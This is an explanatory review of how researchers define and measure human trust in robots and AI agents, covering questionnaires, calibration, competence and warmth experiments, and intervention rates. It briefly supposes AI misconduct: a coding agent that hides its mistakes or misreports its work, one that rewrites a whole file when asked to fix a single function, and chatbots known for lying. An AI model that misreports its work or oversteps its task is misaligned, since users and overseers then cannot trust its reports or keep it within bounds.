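# Measuring Trust in Autonomous Agents: Performance-Based Trust, Relation-Based Trust and the Main Scales

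## What trust in a machine is and what it takes to measure it

Researchers in psychology and engineering study how far users trust robots, automated controllers and AI systems, why they trust them, and whether the machines deserve it. A user may trust a machine because it does its task reliably or because it seems sincere and well-meaning. Researchers measure both kinds of trust by observing what users do and by giving them questionnaires. Much of the early work dealt with aircraft cockpits and industrial plants. The field now also covers chatbots and software agents that act on a user's computer.

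Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands. In manual mode it stops so that the user can approve or refuse the next command, but users can also let it run without stopping. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* cites Anthropic's figures from February 2026, which show that new users approve everything automatically in about 20 percent of their sessions and that the share passes 40 percent after some 750 sessions. The increase looks like trust growing with experience, but experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, at about 9 percent of its work steps compared with 5 percent for beginners.

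Approval rates also depend on the type of request. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of single permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent presents. Since August 2026, an automated check has replaced the prompts by default on the Pro, Max and Team subscriptions, so a new user can now let the agent act without approval and without having chosen to do so. Trust is hard to infer from any of these numbers. Someone who approves the hundredth prompt in a row may have learned that the agent is careful, or may have stopped reading the prompts.

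### Uncertainty and vulnerability

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives one of the two definitions of trust that AI researchers cite most. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine.

Trust requires both uncertainty about the outcome and vulnerability, which means having something to lose. A programmer who checks every line of an agent's code before it runs, and can easily tell that it is right, does not need to trust the agent because the outcome is not in doubt. If the agent is working on a scratch copy that nobody needs, the programmer can let it do anything without trusting it, even if they expect it to fail. An experiment in which participants lose nothing when the robot fails is therefore a doubtful test of trust.

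Trust requires more than risk or predictability. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, give the example of a farmer who plants crops and hopes for rain. The farmer takes a risk on the weather but doesn't trust it, because there is no other party to be vulnerable to. A boss who always punishes employees for reporting bad news is predictable, but employees don't trust the boss enough to report it.

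### From trustworthiness to reliance

Mayer and colleagues were writing about people at work, but their model has shaped most later thinking about trust in machines. It begins with three judgements that the trustor (the one who trusts) makes about the trustee. Ability is skill in a particular domain, so a brilliant analyst may still be the wrong person to send to an important customer. Benevolence is the trustee's wish to do the trustor good, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is the trustee's adherence to principles that the trustor finds acceptable. A trustee may have some of these qualities and lack others. A mentor with great ability and known integrity may have no attachment to a junior colleague, who would then be unwise to confess mistakes to that mentor. A kindly but incompetent mentor could damage the colleague's career by accident.

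These judgements, together with the trustor's general readiness to trust, produce trust, which Mayer and colleagues define as a willingness to be vulnerable to the other party whether or not one can monitor or control what that party does. The trustor then compares this trust with the risk that the situation carries for reasons unconnected with the trustee, and acts only if the trust is greater. A programmer who trusts an agent equally in both cases may therefore let it work on a hobby project but keep it away from a hospital's billing records. Mayer and colleagues call acting on trust "risk-taking in the relationship", because the trustor takes no risk until then. The outcome, good or bad, feeds back into the judgements of ability, benevolence and integrity.

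The model needs some adjustment before it can be applied to machines. Lee and See match ability, integrity and benevolence with performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why somebody built it). Purpose is the hardest to match because automation has no intentions of its own. Lee and See argue that it embodies its designers' intentions, and that people will attribute motives to a machine anyway once it starts to talk. Performance-based and relation-based trust diverge at about this point.

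Lee and See define trust as an attitude, while Mayer and colleagues define it as something closer to an intention. *Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024) illustrates the difference with a driver who sincerely says that the navigation system finds the best route at rush hour and then takes the usual road. The paper reconciles the definitions by treating Lee and See's attitude as perceived trustworthiness, which the driver weighs against perceived risk to form an intention. Under this scheme, however, the question "How much do you trust this system?" would no longer measure trust. *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Lewis, Sycara and Walker, 2018) finds general agreement that trust is best understood as an attitude. On that definition, the sequence starts with trustworthiness, which is a property of the agent and depends on how good its code really is and whether its reports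 are true. Next come trust, the user's attitude towards the agent; intention, the user's plan to hand over the task; and reliance, actually handing it over.

People who trust a machine don't always use it. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on, or who find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. A programmer may trust an agent completely but still write the program by hand because they enjoy writing code. A researcher who measured trust by delegation would wrongly conclude that this programmer has little trust in the agent.

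People may also have to rely on a system they trust little, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) describe a similar pattern in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, based on interviews with eight graduate students in computer science. One student called AI terrible at mathematics but added, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." The students trusted their teaching assistants more but consulted them less, because they were embarrassed or didn't want to be a bother. The interviews rely on self-report and are too few to show how widespread this is, but they do show that people sometimes rely more on the source they trust less. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) also cites an experimental finding that the complexity and uncertainty of a task changed how much users relied on an AI system but not how much they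 trusted it.

Some sociologists would deny that people's attitude to robots is trust at all. Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025) explain why in *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* Trust between people is mutual, creates obligations, and exposes the trustor to betrayal. A robot can disappoint its user by breaking down, but it can't betray anyone, so roboticists may be studying mere reliance. "Reliance" here means regarding something as a dependable tool, which is an attitude, whereas Lee and See use the word for behaviour. In this sense of the word, the objection changes little about performance-based trust except its name. It is a stronger objection to claims that people trust a machine's sincerity, although Wacquez and colleagues grant that users often hold robots to social norms and react to a breach much as they would with a person.

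### General tendencies and calibration

Some people trust more readily than others before they know anything about the trustee. Psychologists call this tendency dispositional trust, or propensity to trust. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021) separates it from the other components of Mayer's model because it does not depend on the person's history with the particular teammate. Researchers usually measure it before the interaction starts. The tendency to trust people and the tendency to trust machines need separate questions. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) used four statements about trusting people, six about trusting machines (including "My tendency to trust machines is high"), and a third set about the system under study.

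*More Than a Feeling* (2021) cites several studies in which people with a higher general propensity to trust also placed more trust in a specific system. But Lewis and colleagues point out that an operator can be well disposed to automation in general and still have very little trust in a particular machine. A trusting disposition also doesn't imply gullibility. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4 percent of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with 18.7 percent for low scorers. They suggest, tentatively, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do.

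Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the agent's actual capabilities. Overtrust is trust that exceeds those capabilities, and it can lead to misuse. For example, the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned and the crew failed to step in, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, leads to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See also distinguish resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. When it is poor, a large improvement in the machine barely changes the user's trust. Specificity is whether trust applies to the right part of the machine or the right moment. For example, a programmer might trust an agent to write tests but not to alter a database.

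Calibration is easier to define than to measure. An average of 5.2 on a seven-point trust questionnaire and a success rate of 92 percent have no common unit, so these two numbers alone can't show whether trust is too high. It is easier to vary the machine's reliability and see whether trust changes with it, which is a test of resolution. Even good calibration doesn't guarantee a good decision. Wisniewski and colleagues describe a driver who judges the navigation system accurately but underrates their own sense of direction, and so follows the system when their usual road would have been better.

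### How a trust questionnaire works

Researchers can't observe an attitude directly, so most of them ask people about it. A questionnaire consists of items, which are single statements or questions that respondents rate on a numbered scale. A group of items that researchers score together is a subscale. Here is an invented questionnaire of four items about a coding agent, with one person's answers from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

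| Item | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's code works. | 6 | 6 |
| I can depend on the agent to finish a task. | 5 | 5 |
| The agent is honest about what it has done. | 3 | 3 |
| The agent hides its mistakes. | 6 | 2 |

Agreement with the last item signals low trust, so it needs reverse scoring. The researcher subtracts the answer from 8, which turns 6 into 2. (On a five-point scale, the researcher subtracts from 6.) *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019) includes a real item of this kind, "For the most part, I distrust machines." The two performance items average 5.5 and the two honesty items average 2.5. The overall mean is 4.0, the same as for a person who answered 4 to every item, though the two people view the agent quite differently.

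Cronbach's alpha is the usual figure for how consistently the items vary together. It compares the variance of the total score (how widely respondents' totals spread) with the variances of the single items. For *k* items,

α = *k* / (*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total).

If the items are uncorrelated, the variance of the total is the sum of the item variances and alpha is 0. If the items all correlate at 1 and have equal variances, alpha is 1. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation.) Suppose each of the four items above has a variance of 1, items within each pair correlate at 0.8, and items from different pairs correlate at 0.3. The item variances add up to 4, the total has a variance of 9.6, and alpha is 0.78.

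An acceptable Cronbach's alpha doesn't show that a scale's items all measure one thing. *Feasibility of a multimodal AI-based clinical assessment platform in emergency care* (2025) calls an alpha of 0.76 acceptable for a trust questionnaire whose subscales gave rather different results, 3.62 out of 5 for the system's performance and 4.40 for its developers' intentions. Alpha also rises with the number of items. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* reports 0.94 for its 12-item scale of trust in the system and 0.93 for the four items on trusting people. If the items within each scale have equal variances, these nearly identical alphas imply an average correlation between items of about 0.57 in the longer scale and 0.77 in the shorter one.

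Researchers use factor analysis to find out how many things a questionnaire measures. Exploratory factor analysis uses the correlations between items to find groups that move together. Each group suggests a factor, and an item's loading is how strongly it is related to that factor. The invented questionnaire would yield two factors. For *Towards a unified measure of general interpersonal trust*, Hoang, Tanner and colleagues (2024) gave 155 students six established questionnaires on trust in other people, with 115 items in all. Exploratory analysis produced ten factors. Four made little sense, and the researchers named the other six after reading the items in each. They later dropped two more, partly on theoretical grounds, and ended with a 14-item scale covering confidence in others and beliefs about their reliability, honesty and trustworthiness. Such a result involves a fair amount of judgement.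 Confirmatory factor analysis is stricter because the researcher states in advance which items belong to which factor, then checks how well that structure reproduces the correlations, ideally in a fresh sample.

None of this establishes validity, the degree to which a scale measures what its makers say it does. Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same or a closely related thing. Hoang and colleagues found an encouraging correlation of 0.7 between two established subscales of general trust, but a subscale on risk aversion correlated at no more than 0.28 with any other measure. Scales about robots can do worse. In *Trust in the Danger Zone* (2022), high expectations of automation correlated at only 0.24 with the intention to rely on robots, and the dispositional scales did not reduce to a single dimension of trust.

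Predictive validity is a scale's ability to predict something outside the questionnaire. Some of Hoang and colleagues' factors predicted whether people would accept recycled water, even after allowing for disgust sensitivity, sex and politics. For trust in a machine, the obvious outcome to predict is reliance, but this test is harder to interpret. A scale can measure the attitude well and still predict little because users were short of time, had no alternative, or never changed a default setting. Wisniewski and colleagues therefore want experimenters to control for such influences before treating use of a system as a sign of trust.

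## Performance-based and relation-based trust

Law and Scheutz (2019), in *Trust*, reviewed recent experiments with robots and divided people's trust in them into two kinds. Performance-based trust is trust that a robot is reliable, capable and competent at its task, so that nobody has to supervise it. This trust may also depend on how transparent, responsive and predictable the robot is. Relation-based trust is trust in a robot as a social agent. The person expects the robot to be sincere and ethical and to know the norms of the society around it, and may be emotionally vulnerable to it.

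Either kind of trust can exist without the other. A factory might trust a robot with a critical job but keep it away from people. A nursing home might welcome a robot as a companion for its residents but not let it sort their pills. Some jobs call for both. People choosing a robot teammate for a competitive game want it to play well, but they also have to get along with it. A coding agent has to write code that works and tell the user when its code fails.

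### What 33 experiments measured

Law and Scheutz found 33 papers on trust in robots from 2018 and 2019. For each paper, they recorded the definition of trust, the research question, and any behavioural measure of trust. They classified the question by what the researchers had varied. It was performance-based if they varied, for example, how many errors the robot made, and relation-based if they varied whether its voice was male or female or how trustworthy its face looked. They called the question mixed if the researchers varied, for example, how a robot explained its mistakes, because an explanation affects how people judge the robot's work but is also a social act.

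The four types of behavioural measure were taking over from the robot, choosing who should do a task, acting differently around the robot, and following its advice. Law and Scheutz sorted these measures, too, by the kind of trust they reflected, with the following totals.

| Question | Papers | Performance-based measure | Mixed measure | Relation-based measure | No behavioural measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
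| Performance-based | 11 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Relation-based | 8 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Mixed | 14 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 6 |

Researchers studying performance-based trust always chose a measure that matched their question, but among those studying relation-based trust, only Behrens and colleagues did. They varied the gender of a robot's voice and recorded how much personal information people would share with it, though they did not define trust.

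The other three relation-based studies with a behavioural measure mix the two kinds of trust. Ghazali and colleagues described trust as something people need before they can rely on a social robot for physical or even emotional support, but measured it by whether participants took a robot's advice on what to put in a drink for an alien. Sanders and colleagues compared trust in humans with trust in robots, which Law and Scheutz count as a relational question, but asked participants to imagine they were supervisors hiring for a job. A supervisor's choice probably depends on who will do the job better. Herse and colleagues studied whether people trust a robot more when it considers their preferences before recommending a restaurant, but used a definition of trust based on reliability.

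Three of the eight papers on relation-based trust used the Trust in Automation Scale, which was designed for automated systems rather than social agents. Law and Scheutz advise researchers studying relation-based trust to prefer questionnaires about trust in a social agent.

Law and Scheutz's classification is open to dispute, because a social cue can change performance-based trust. Kraus and colleagues found that people trusted robots more when the robots had stereotypically male personalities and tasks. Law and Scheutz class this as a relation-based question, but the participants may have thought that the "male" robots were more competent. They also class as relation-based a study of people's tendency to believe that automation is perfect, which looks like a belief about performance. Some of the mismatches may therefore come from the classification rather than the experiments. Sorting the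 questions differently would not change the shortage of relation-based measures, however. Of the 33 papers, 19 had a behavioural measure, and only one of these measures was purely relation-based.

### Trust as a five-place relation

Law and Scheutz think that researchers need agreed definitions before their questions and measures can line up, and they propose a formal one. Their example is a robot that has to take out the kitchen trash once dinner is over. The example contains a trustee, a behaviour, a context and a time. Adding the trustor gives a relation with five places:

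entrust(*A*, *B*, *X*, *Y*, *t*)

This means that *A* entrusts *B* with behaviour *X* in context *Y* at time *t*. For example, Ana (*A*) might entrust her household robot (*B*) with taking out the trash (*X*) in the kitchen (*Y*) after dinner (*t*). Changing any of the five gives a new claim, which may be false even when the original is true. Ana may not let the robot near the bin in her study, where she leaves contracts on the floor beside it, and she may worry about the noise at three in the morning. The question "Do you trust the robot?" specifies only *A* and *B*, so two people who agree about the robot may answer differently because they have different tasks in mind.

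Law and Scheutz offer a second notation, trusts-that(*A*, *B*, φ), where φ stands for "*X* in *Y* at *t*". They present it as an alternative to the first, although entrusting is an act (they define it as assigning responsibility for something) and trusting that the robot will do something is an attitude.

Neither notation includes what Ana stands to lose. The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), had made this central to an earlier three-place formula, in which *A* trusts *B* with a valued thing *C*. On her account, the trustee usually has some discretion over how to look after *C*, and can fail by doing too much as well as too little. Baier's example is a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting it. The babysitter may have goodwill but has still acted in an untrustworthy way, because nobody entrusted them with decorating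 the house. The same could be true of a coding agent that is asked to fix one function and rewrites the whole file.

The five-place formula also doesn't include why *A* trusts *B*, so it can't by itself separate performance-based from relation-based trust. Ana may let the robot into her study because it never drops anything, or because she believes it won't pass on what its camera records there. To tell these apart, a researcher has to use *X*, asking about "carrying the bin without spilling it" and "keeping what it sees private" as two separate behaviours.

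It is unclear whether relation-based trust can be divided this finely. Wacquez and colleagues quote the philosopher Lars Hertzberg, who holds that "If I trust someone there cannot be certain respects in which I distrust him." On this view, a person who trusts a robot only with *X* in *Y* at *t* has kept the final judgement and is merely relying on the robot. This seems too strict even for trust between people. Baier points out that someone who confides in a friend trusts her to listen and keep the secret, but usually not to step in and solve the problem. Still, trust between people does extend beyond the situations in which it formed. Law and Scheutz give the example of Mary, who will probably trust her friend John to collect her mother from the airport although she has never seen him make the drive. Trust in robots appears to extend less freely. In two of the studies Law and Scheutz reviewed,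 participants watched a robot do one task and then rated their trust in it for others. Their trust carried over mainly to similar tasks and to easy ones. Both studies dealt with the robot's capabilities, so they don't show whether people who find a robot honest in one matter expect it to be honest in another.

### Two older distinctions

In 1995 the management researcher McAllister distinguished cognition-based from affect-based trust between colleagues. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes cognitive trust as a rational conclusion from evidence about someone's capacities, and affective trust as based on an emotional response to the person. This distinction concerns the grounds for trust, whereas Law and Scheutz's similar-looking distinction between performance-based and relation-based trust concerns what the trustor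 expects the trustee to do.

Relation-based trust can rest on evidence without any affection. A company may hire an auditor whom nobody likes because her reports have passed every check for twenty years. Its trust in her honesty is relation-based because it concerns her sincerity and principles. Performance-based trust can also have an emotional basis, as when a driver who is fond of an old car feels sure it will start on a cold morning despite its failures last winter. A researcher who used a measure of affective trust to study whether people think a chatbot is honest would miss those who trust it only because they have checked its claims and found them true.

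Social psychologists use another pair, competence and warmth, for the two main dimensions on which people judge one another. Fiske and colleagues define competence as traits related to perceived ability and warmth as traits related to perceived intent. Competence is close to what performance-based trust requires. Warmth is further from relation-based trust, because it combines meaning well with being pleasant. The standard warmth scale includes "sincere" and "well-intentioned" but also "friendly" and "good-natured", so a perfectly honest but unfriendly auditor would get a middling score. Of the terms Mayer and colleagues used for trust at work, benevolence corresponds fairly well to warmth, but integrity has no obvious counterpart in either dimension.

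Impressions of a person's competence and warmth are different from trust. Someone can find a stranger on television warm and competent without depending on that stranger for anything. Psychologists expect these impressions to lead to trust when something is at stake, and experiments can test this.

### Varying a robot's competence and its warmth

In *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?*, Christoforakos, Gallucci and colleagues (2021) tested it with a robot in two online studies. Participants watched a video of about a minute showing the humanoid service robot Pepper playing a shell game, in which a player hides a small object under one of three shells and shuffles them.

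In the competence study, 155 people saw the robot guess where the object was. It was right three times out of four in one condition and once out of four in the other. In the warmth study, with 157 other people, the robot stood beside a human player who guessed instead. The warm robot sympathised after a lost round, gave correct advice and cheered when the player won. The cold robot belittled the player, gave misleading advice and cheered when the player lost. The robot appeared to know the right answer in both conditions, so that the cold robot would not seem less able.

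Participants then completed two measures of trust. Anticipated trust was the average of five items, rated from 1 to 7, about having faith in the system's decisions. Attributed trustworthiness was the average rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the words "trustworthy", "good", "truthful", "unbiased" and "honest" described the robot.

| What varied | Anticipated trust, high condition | Anticipated trust, low condition | Attributed trustworthiness, high condition | Attributed trustworthiness, low condition |
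|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.03 | 2.10 | 3.23 | 2.70 |
| Warmth | 3.40 | 2.90 | 3.37 | 2.22 |

All four differences were statistically significant, but their sizes varied widely. Christoforakos and colleagues report them as partial eta squared, the share of the variation in scores that a factor accounts for once the effects of the other factors are set aside. Competence accounted for 14.5 percent of the variation in anticipated trust, and warmth for 3.2 percent. For attributed trustworthiness, the figures were 10.2 percent for competence and 29.4 percent for warmth. The robot's skill mattered more than its intentions to whether people would take its word on a decision, but less to whether they called it honest and good.

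The correlations support the same conclusion. Even in the warmth study, anticipated trust correlated more strongly with the robot's perceived competence (0.48) than with its perceived warmth (0.33). Attributed trustworthiness correlated more strongly with warmth (0.74) than with competence (0.49), so the two trust measures captured rather different things.

The comparison between competence and warmth is only rough, because no participant saw a robot that varied in both. The experiment therefore can't show how people judge a skilful robot that means them harm. The size of each effect also depends on how strongly the researchers varied each quality, and a robot that gloats over a player's defeat is an extreme case of coldness. The warmth study also varied more than the robot's manner. The cold robot gave bad advice, so players who wanted to win had every reason to ignore it, however much it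 knew. This makes the effect of warmth harder to isolate, but it also shows why intentions matter to reliance, since an adviser's skill doesn't help someone the adviser wants to mislead.

Christoforakos and colleagues also varied how humanlike the robot was. Half of the participants in each study saw a robot with a name, a voice and gestures, and the rest saw a nameless one that displayed its answers on a tablet. This made no significant difference to either measure of trust. The researchers suspect the contrast was too weak, since the robot's body was the same in every video.

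A more serious limitation is that participants only watched and had nothing to lose if the robot was wrong. By Lee and See's definition, the study therefore measured the trust people expected to have, not trust under risk. This anticipated trust stayed below the midpoint of the scale in every condition, including the one with the helpful robot.

### Morality and performance in trust in AI

Everett and colleagues, psychologists at Kent and Oxford, reviewed the research on AI more broadly and concluded that people's trust in it depends on both performance and morality. Earlier reviewers had treated performance as the main influence on trust. Everett and colleagues think this may have made sense when automated systems did little, but not now that people talk to AI systems and ask them for advice. They give the example of autonomous weapons, which better sensors could make more efficient than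 soldiers. People still strongly distrust and disapprove of these weapons, largely because they consider the weapons less moral.

The review uses the term "moral trust", which comes from a questionnaire called the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust. Moral trust combines the belief that an agent is ethical with the belief that it is sincere. Older research on trust between people paid less attention to sincerity than to benevolence and integrity, and sincerity was rarely an issue with early algorithms. Everett and colleagues argue that it matters more now because chatbots have a reputation for lying. Relation-based trust is slightly broader than moral trust because it also covers whether an agent understands social norms. For example, mourners may lose trust in a companion robot that tells jokes at a funeral, even though it has done nothing dishonest or unethical.

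Several findings in the review support the view that morality matters to trust in AI. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, found that trust rose both with performance and with the perception that a system follows rules and means well. In another study, people rated an AI as more trustworthy when it became more moral and when it performed better. Which matters more depends on the system. Claessens and Everett compared 20 AI systems and found that performance was the stronger indicator of trust for some, such as Google Maps, and morality for others, such as autonomous killer drones. In the meta-analysis, performance predicted trust better for algorithms and automated vehicles than for social robots and chatbots.

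These results make it hard to maintain that people care only about performance, but they are weaker evidence of how much morality adds to trust. Someone may disapprove of killer drones on principle while fully expecting them to hit their targets, and "distrust" may not be the right word for this. Everett and colleagues note that many trust questionnaires combine items about performance with items about morality. If a trust score includes the item "The system has integrity", it will correlate with perceived morality no matter what people's overall trust depends on. A better test is to score performance and morality separately and see whether the scores diverge, which Everett and colleagues say has been studied much less.

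### The objection that people can only rely on machines

Many philosophers would say that relation-based trust in a machine is a mistake. The usual starting point is Baier's paper, which distinguishes trusting people from merely relying on them by defining trust as reliance on their goodwill. After someone has poisoned food in the local shop, customers may have no choice but to keep shopping there. They can rely on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners, and on the shopkeeper's wish for profit, without trusting anybody. Similarly, Kant's neighbours are said to have set their clocks by his regular habits. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were relying on his habits and not on his goodwill.

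*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) applies this line of thought to AI. It criticizes the European Commission's expert group on AI, which had called for "trustworthy AI" and applied the term to the technology itself as well as the people behind it. The paper sets out three philosophical accounts of trust. On the rational account, to trust someone is to predict that they will do what one needs, whatever their motive. On the affective account, the trustor expects the trustee to act out of goodwill and to be moved by the fact that the trustor is counting on them. On the normative account, the trustee must have a commitment to the trustor and be someone others can hold responsible for breaking it.

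All three accounts require the trustor to have confidence in the trustee, to believe in its competence and to be vulnerable to what it does. Ryan accepts that these conditions can hold when the trustee is an AI. But he argues that AI cannot satisfy the affective account, because it feels nothing and so cannot be moved by anyone's trust, or the normative account, because it is not a proper subject of blame. That leaves the rational account, which Ryan does not consider an account of trust at all. He borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff decently only because he fears legal sanctions. The staff can predict his behaviour and rely on it, but it would be strange to say that they trust him.

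Ryan wrote about narrow AI, systems built for limited tasks, and today's agents can do far more. Their greater ability alone doesn't answer Ryan's argument, which depends on feeling and responsibility. Ryan also worries that if a company can describe its product as a trustworthy agent, it becomes easier to blame the product when something goes wrong.

For people who measure trust, the most useful reply is that they record what users attribute to a machine, whether or not the attribution is correct. Everett and colleagues similarly separate whether AI can take part in a relationship of trust from whether people treat it as if it could. As evidence that people do treat it this way, they cite a study in which participants thought it made sense to speak of trusting an AI, but not of trusting the moon or a number. A ladder would be a harder comparison than the moon, which nobody uses for a task,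 because people do say they trust a ladder and mean only that it will hold. People's reactions to robots that break social norms, which Wacquez and colleagues describe, are better evidence.

Ryan considers a version of this reply by the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, who suggests that people can have "quasi trust" in machines that appear to them as social others. Ryan answers that such trust is misplaced, and says the same of the trust in a thought experiment by Herman Tavani. In it, a self-driving car's robot chauffeur refuses to run a red light when Tavani's wife needs to get to hospital, and Tavani feels let down. Ryan argues that the robot has disappointed Tavani but not betrayed him, and that his trust was never warranted. This criticises Tavani's attitude without denying that he has it. Even misplaced trust affects what people do, and a questionnaire could record it. *Keep Trusting*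 takes the middle position that trust in AI and trust between people are separate notions with a common core.

The objection has more force when researchers ask whether trust is well calibrated. They can compare performance-based trust with how often the machine succeeds. If Ryan is right, the correct amount of relation-based trust in a machine is zero, and any positive score is overtrust. A researcher who disagrees needs another standard of trustworthiness. One candidate is the agent's conduct, such as how often a coding agent's reports about its own work are true. This would show whether users are right to believe the reports, but not whether the agent means well.

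It may also be unclear whom a user is trusting. Ryan has no objection to trusting the people and companies behind a system. He says eBay users rely on the website and trust the company to deal with fraud. Similarly, someone who rates a chatbot as sincere may be thinking of its developer. A questionnaire can distinguish trust in the chatbot from trust in the developer only if it has separate items about the developer's intentions.

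## Intervention and delegation as signs of trust

Researchers can watch what people do with a machine instead of asking how much they trust it. Intervention means taking over, stopping or correcting an agent while it works. Delegation means giving an agent a whole task that the person could have done themselves or given to someone else. Both mainly reflect performance-based trust, since the person is deciding whether the machine will do the job well enough.

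To measure intervention, a researcher sets an agent to work, gives the participant a way to take over, and records whether they do. The count means little without the number of chances. Someone who stops a robot twice in four actions has intervened half the time, while someone who stops it twice in 40 has hardly intervened at all. The usual measure is therefore a rate:

intervention rate = interventions / opportunities to intervene

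If a robot picks up objects one at a time, each object is an opportunity to intervene. A car or a factory runs continuously, so researchers may instead record the share of time it spends under automatic control. They take a low intervention rate, or a large share of time under automatic control, as a sign of trust.

### A simulated milk plant

Some of the best-known early experiments used a computer simulation of a plant that pasteurizes milk. Jieun Lee (2020) rebuilt the simulation in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*. Raw milk flows from a vat through a heater. Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius goes to the output vat, cooler milk returns to the start, and hotter milk burns and is wasted. The operator tries to pasteurize as much milk as possible and can set the pump by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. In some runs the pump is faulty, for example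 delivering 10 percent more than the requested flow, or its display is wrong. Operators rate their trust in the pump after each run, and the researcher compares the ratings with the time the pump spent in automatic mode.

Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, found that operators used the automation when they trusted it and did the work by hand when they distrusted it. The more they trusted it, the less they monitored it. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even a fault that didn't affect the plant's overall performance. Distrust spread from one function of a component to another function of the same component, but not to a separate component.

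The evidence that trust predicts use is thinner than this summary suggests. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) lists two correlations between trust and use from Muir and Moray's work, 0.71 and −0.16, each based on six people. With one data point per person, a correlation among six people must reach about 0.81 to be statistically significant.

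Jieun Lee's replication found a correlation of 0.31 between trust and the share of time in automatic mode. The figure comes from 324 runs by only nine students, so it is less certain than the number of runs implies. The analysis left out three other students, who had let the plant crash. Three of the nine never used the automatic controller and another three used it all the time, so the measure could not show changes in trust for those six.

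The students left the pump in automatic mode 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 11.67 percent for Muir and Moray's operators some three decades earlier. In interviews, the students said they found the task hard and expected the controller to score better than they would. Their greater use of automatic mode may reflect low confidence in themselves rather than greater trust in automation.

### Trust minus self-confidence

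Lee and Moray had already studied this possibility in the same kind of plant. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes their 1992 experiment, in which operators ran two pumps and a heater, each of which could be manual or automatic, for 60 trials over three days. A pump failed on trials 26 and 40, and operators rated their trust on a ten-point scale after every trial. Trust rose gently while the pump worked and fell steeply after each fault. But the operators who trusted the automation more did not use it more. The three correlations that Patton lists from this experiment, each based on 18 people, lie between −0.17 and −0.23.

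The missing variable was the operators' confidence in their own manual control. Lee and Moray found that people tend to choose automatic control when their trust in it exceeds this self-confidence, and manual control when it does not. With trust *T* and self-confidence *C* on the same ten-point scale, the deciding quantity is

*D* = *T* − *C*

Here are three invented operators, before and after a fault that lowers everyone's trust by three points.

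| Operator | Trust | Self-confidence | *D* before the fault | Choice | *D* after the fault | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 7 | 5 | +2 | Automatic | −1 | Manual |
| Omar | 7 | 9 | −2 | Manual | −5 | Manual |
| Ruth | 5 | 1 | +4 | Automatic | +1 | Automatic |

Mia and Omar begin with equal trust but behave differently. Ruth trusts the controller less than Omar does but still uses it, because she trusts herself even less. The fault lowers all three people's trust by the same amount, but only Mia changes her behaviour. Behaviour can also change without any change in trust. If there is no fault but Mia practises until her self-confidence reaches 8, *D* falls to −1 and she switches to manual control.

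Real operators don't all switch at exactly zero. In his thesis *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), which Moray supervised, John Lee added a bias for each person, which turned out to correspond to their general attitude to automation. If Mia's bias towards manual control is worth three points, her original advantage of +2 is too small to make her use the controller. A model that followed trust and self-confidence over time, together with these biases, accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 percent of the variance in the use of the three automatic controllers. That is a very good fit for the whole model, but it doesn't show how much trust contributes.

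The rule has held up in newer tasks. Patton's participants managed a simulated warehouse in one experiment and looked for hostile ships in another. In both, they used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their self-confidence.

### The price of an intervention

It is hard to say what an operator in the milk plant stands to lose by leaving the pump alone. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, made the stakes explicit. Their robot arm clears three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time it reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or pick up the object themselves. The team earns or loses points as follows.

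| Outcome | Bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| The robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| The person takes over | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the person thinks the robot will succeed with probability *p*, leaving the glass to the robot is worth 3*p* − 9(1 − *p*) points on average. Taking over is worth zero points, so leaving the robot alone is better only if *p* is above 0.75. The threshold is two thirds for the can, and there is none for a bottle, because a failure loses no points. Someone who puts the robot's chances at 0.7 should therefore leave the can to the robot but take over the glass. This means a person who intervenes on the glass may still trust the robot a fair amount. Intervening on a bottle makes little sense at any level of trust, at least for someone who cares only about points.

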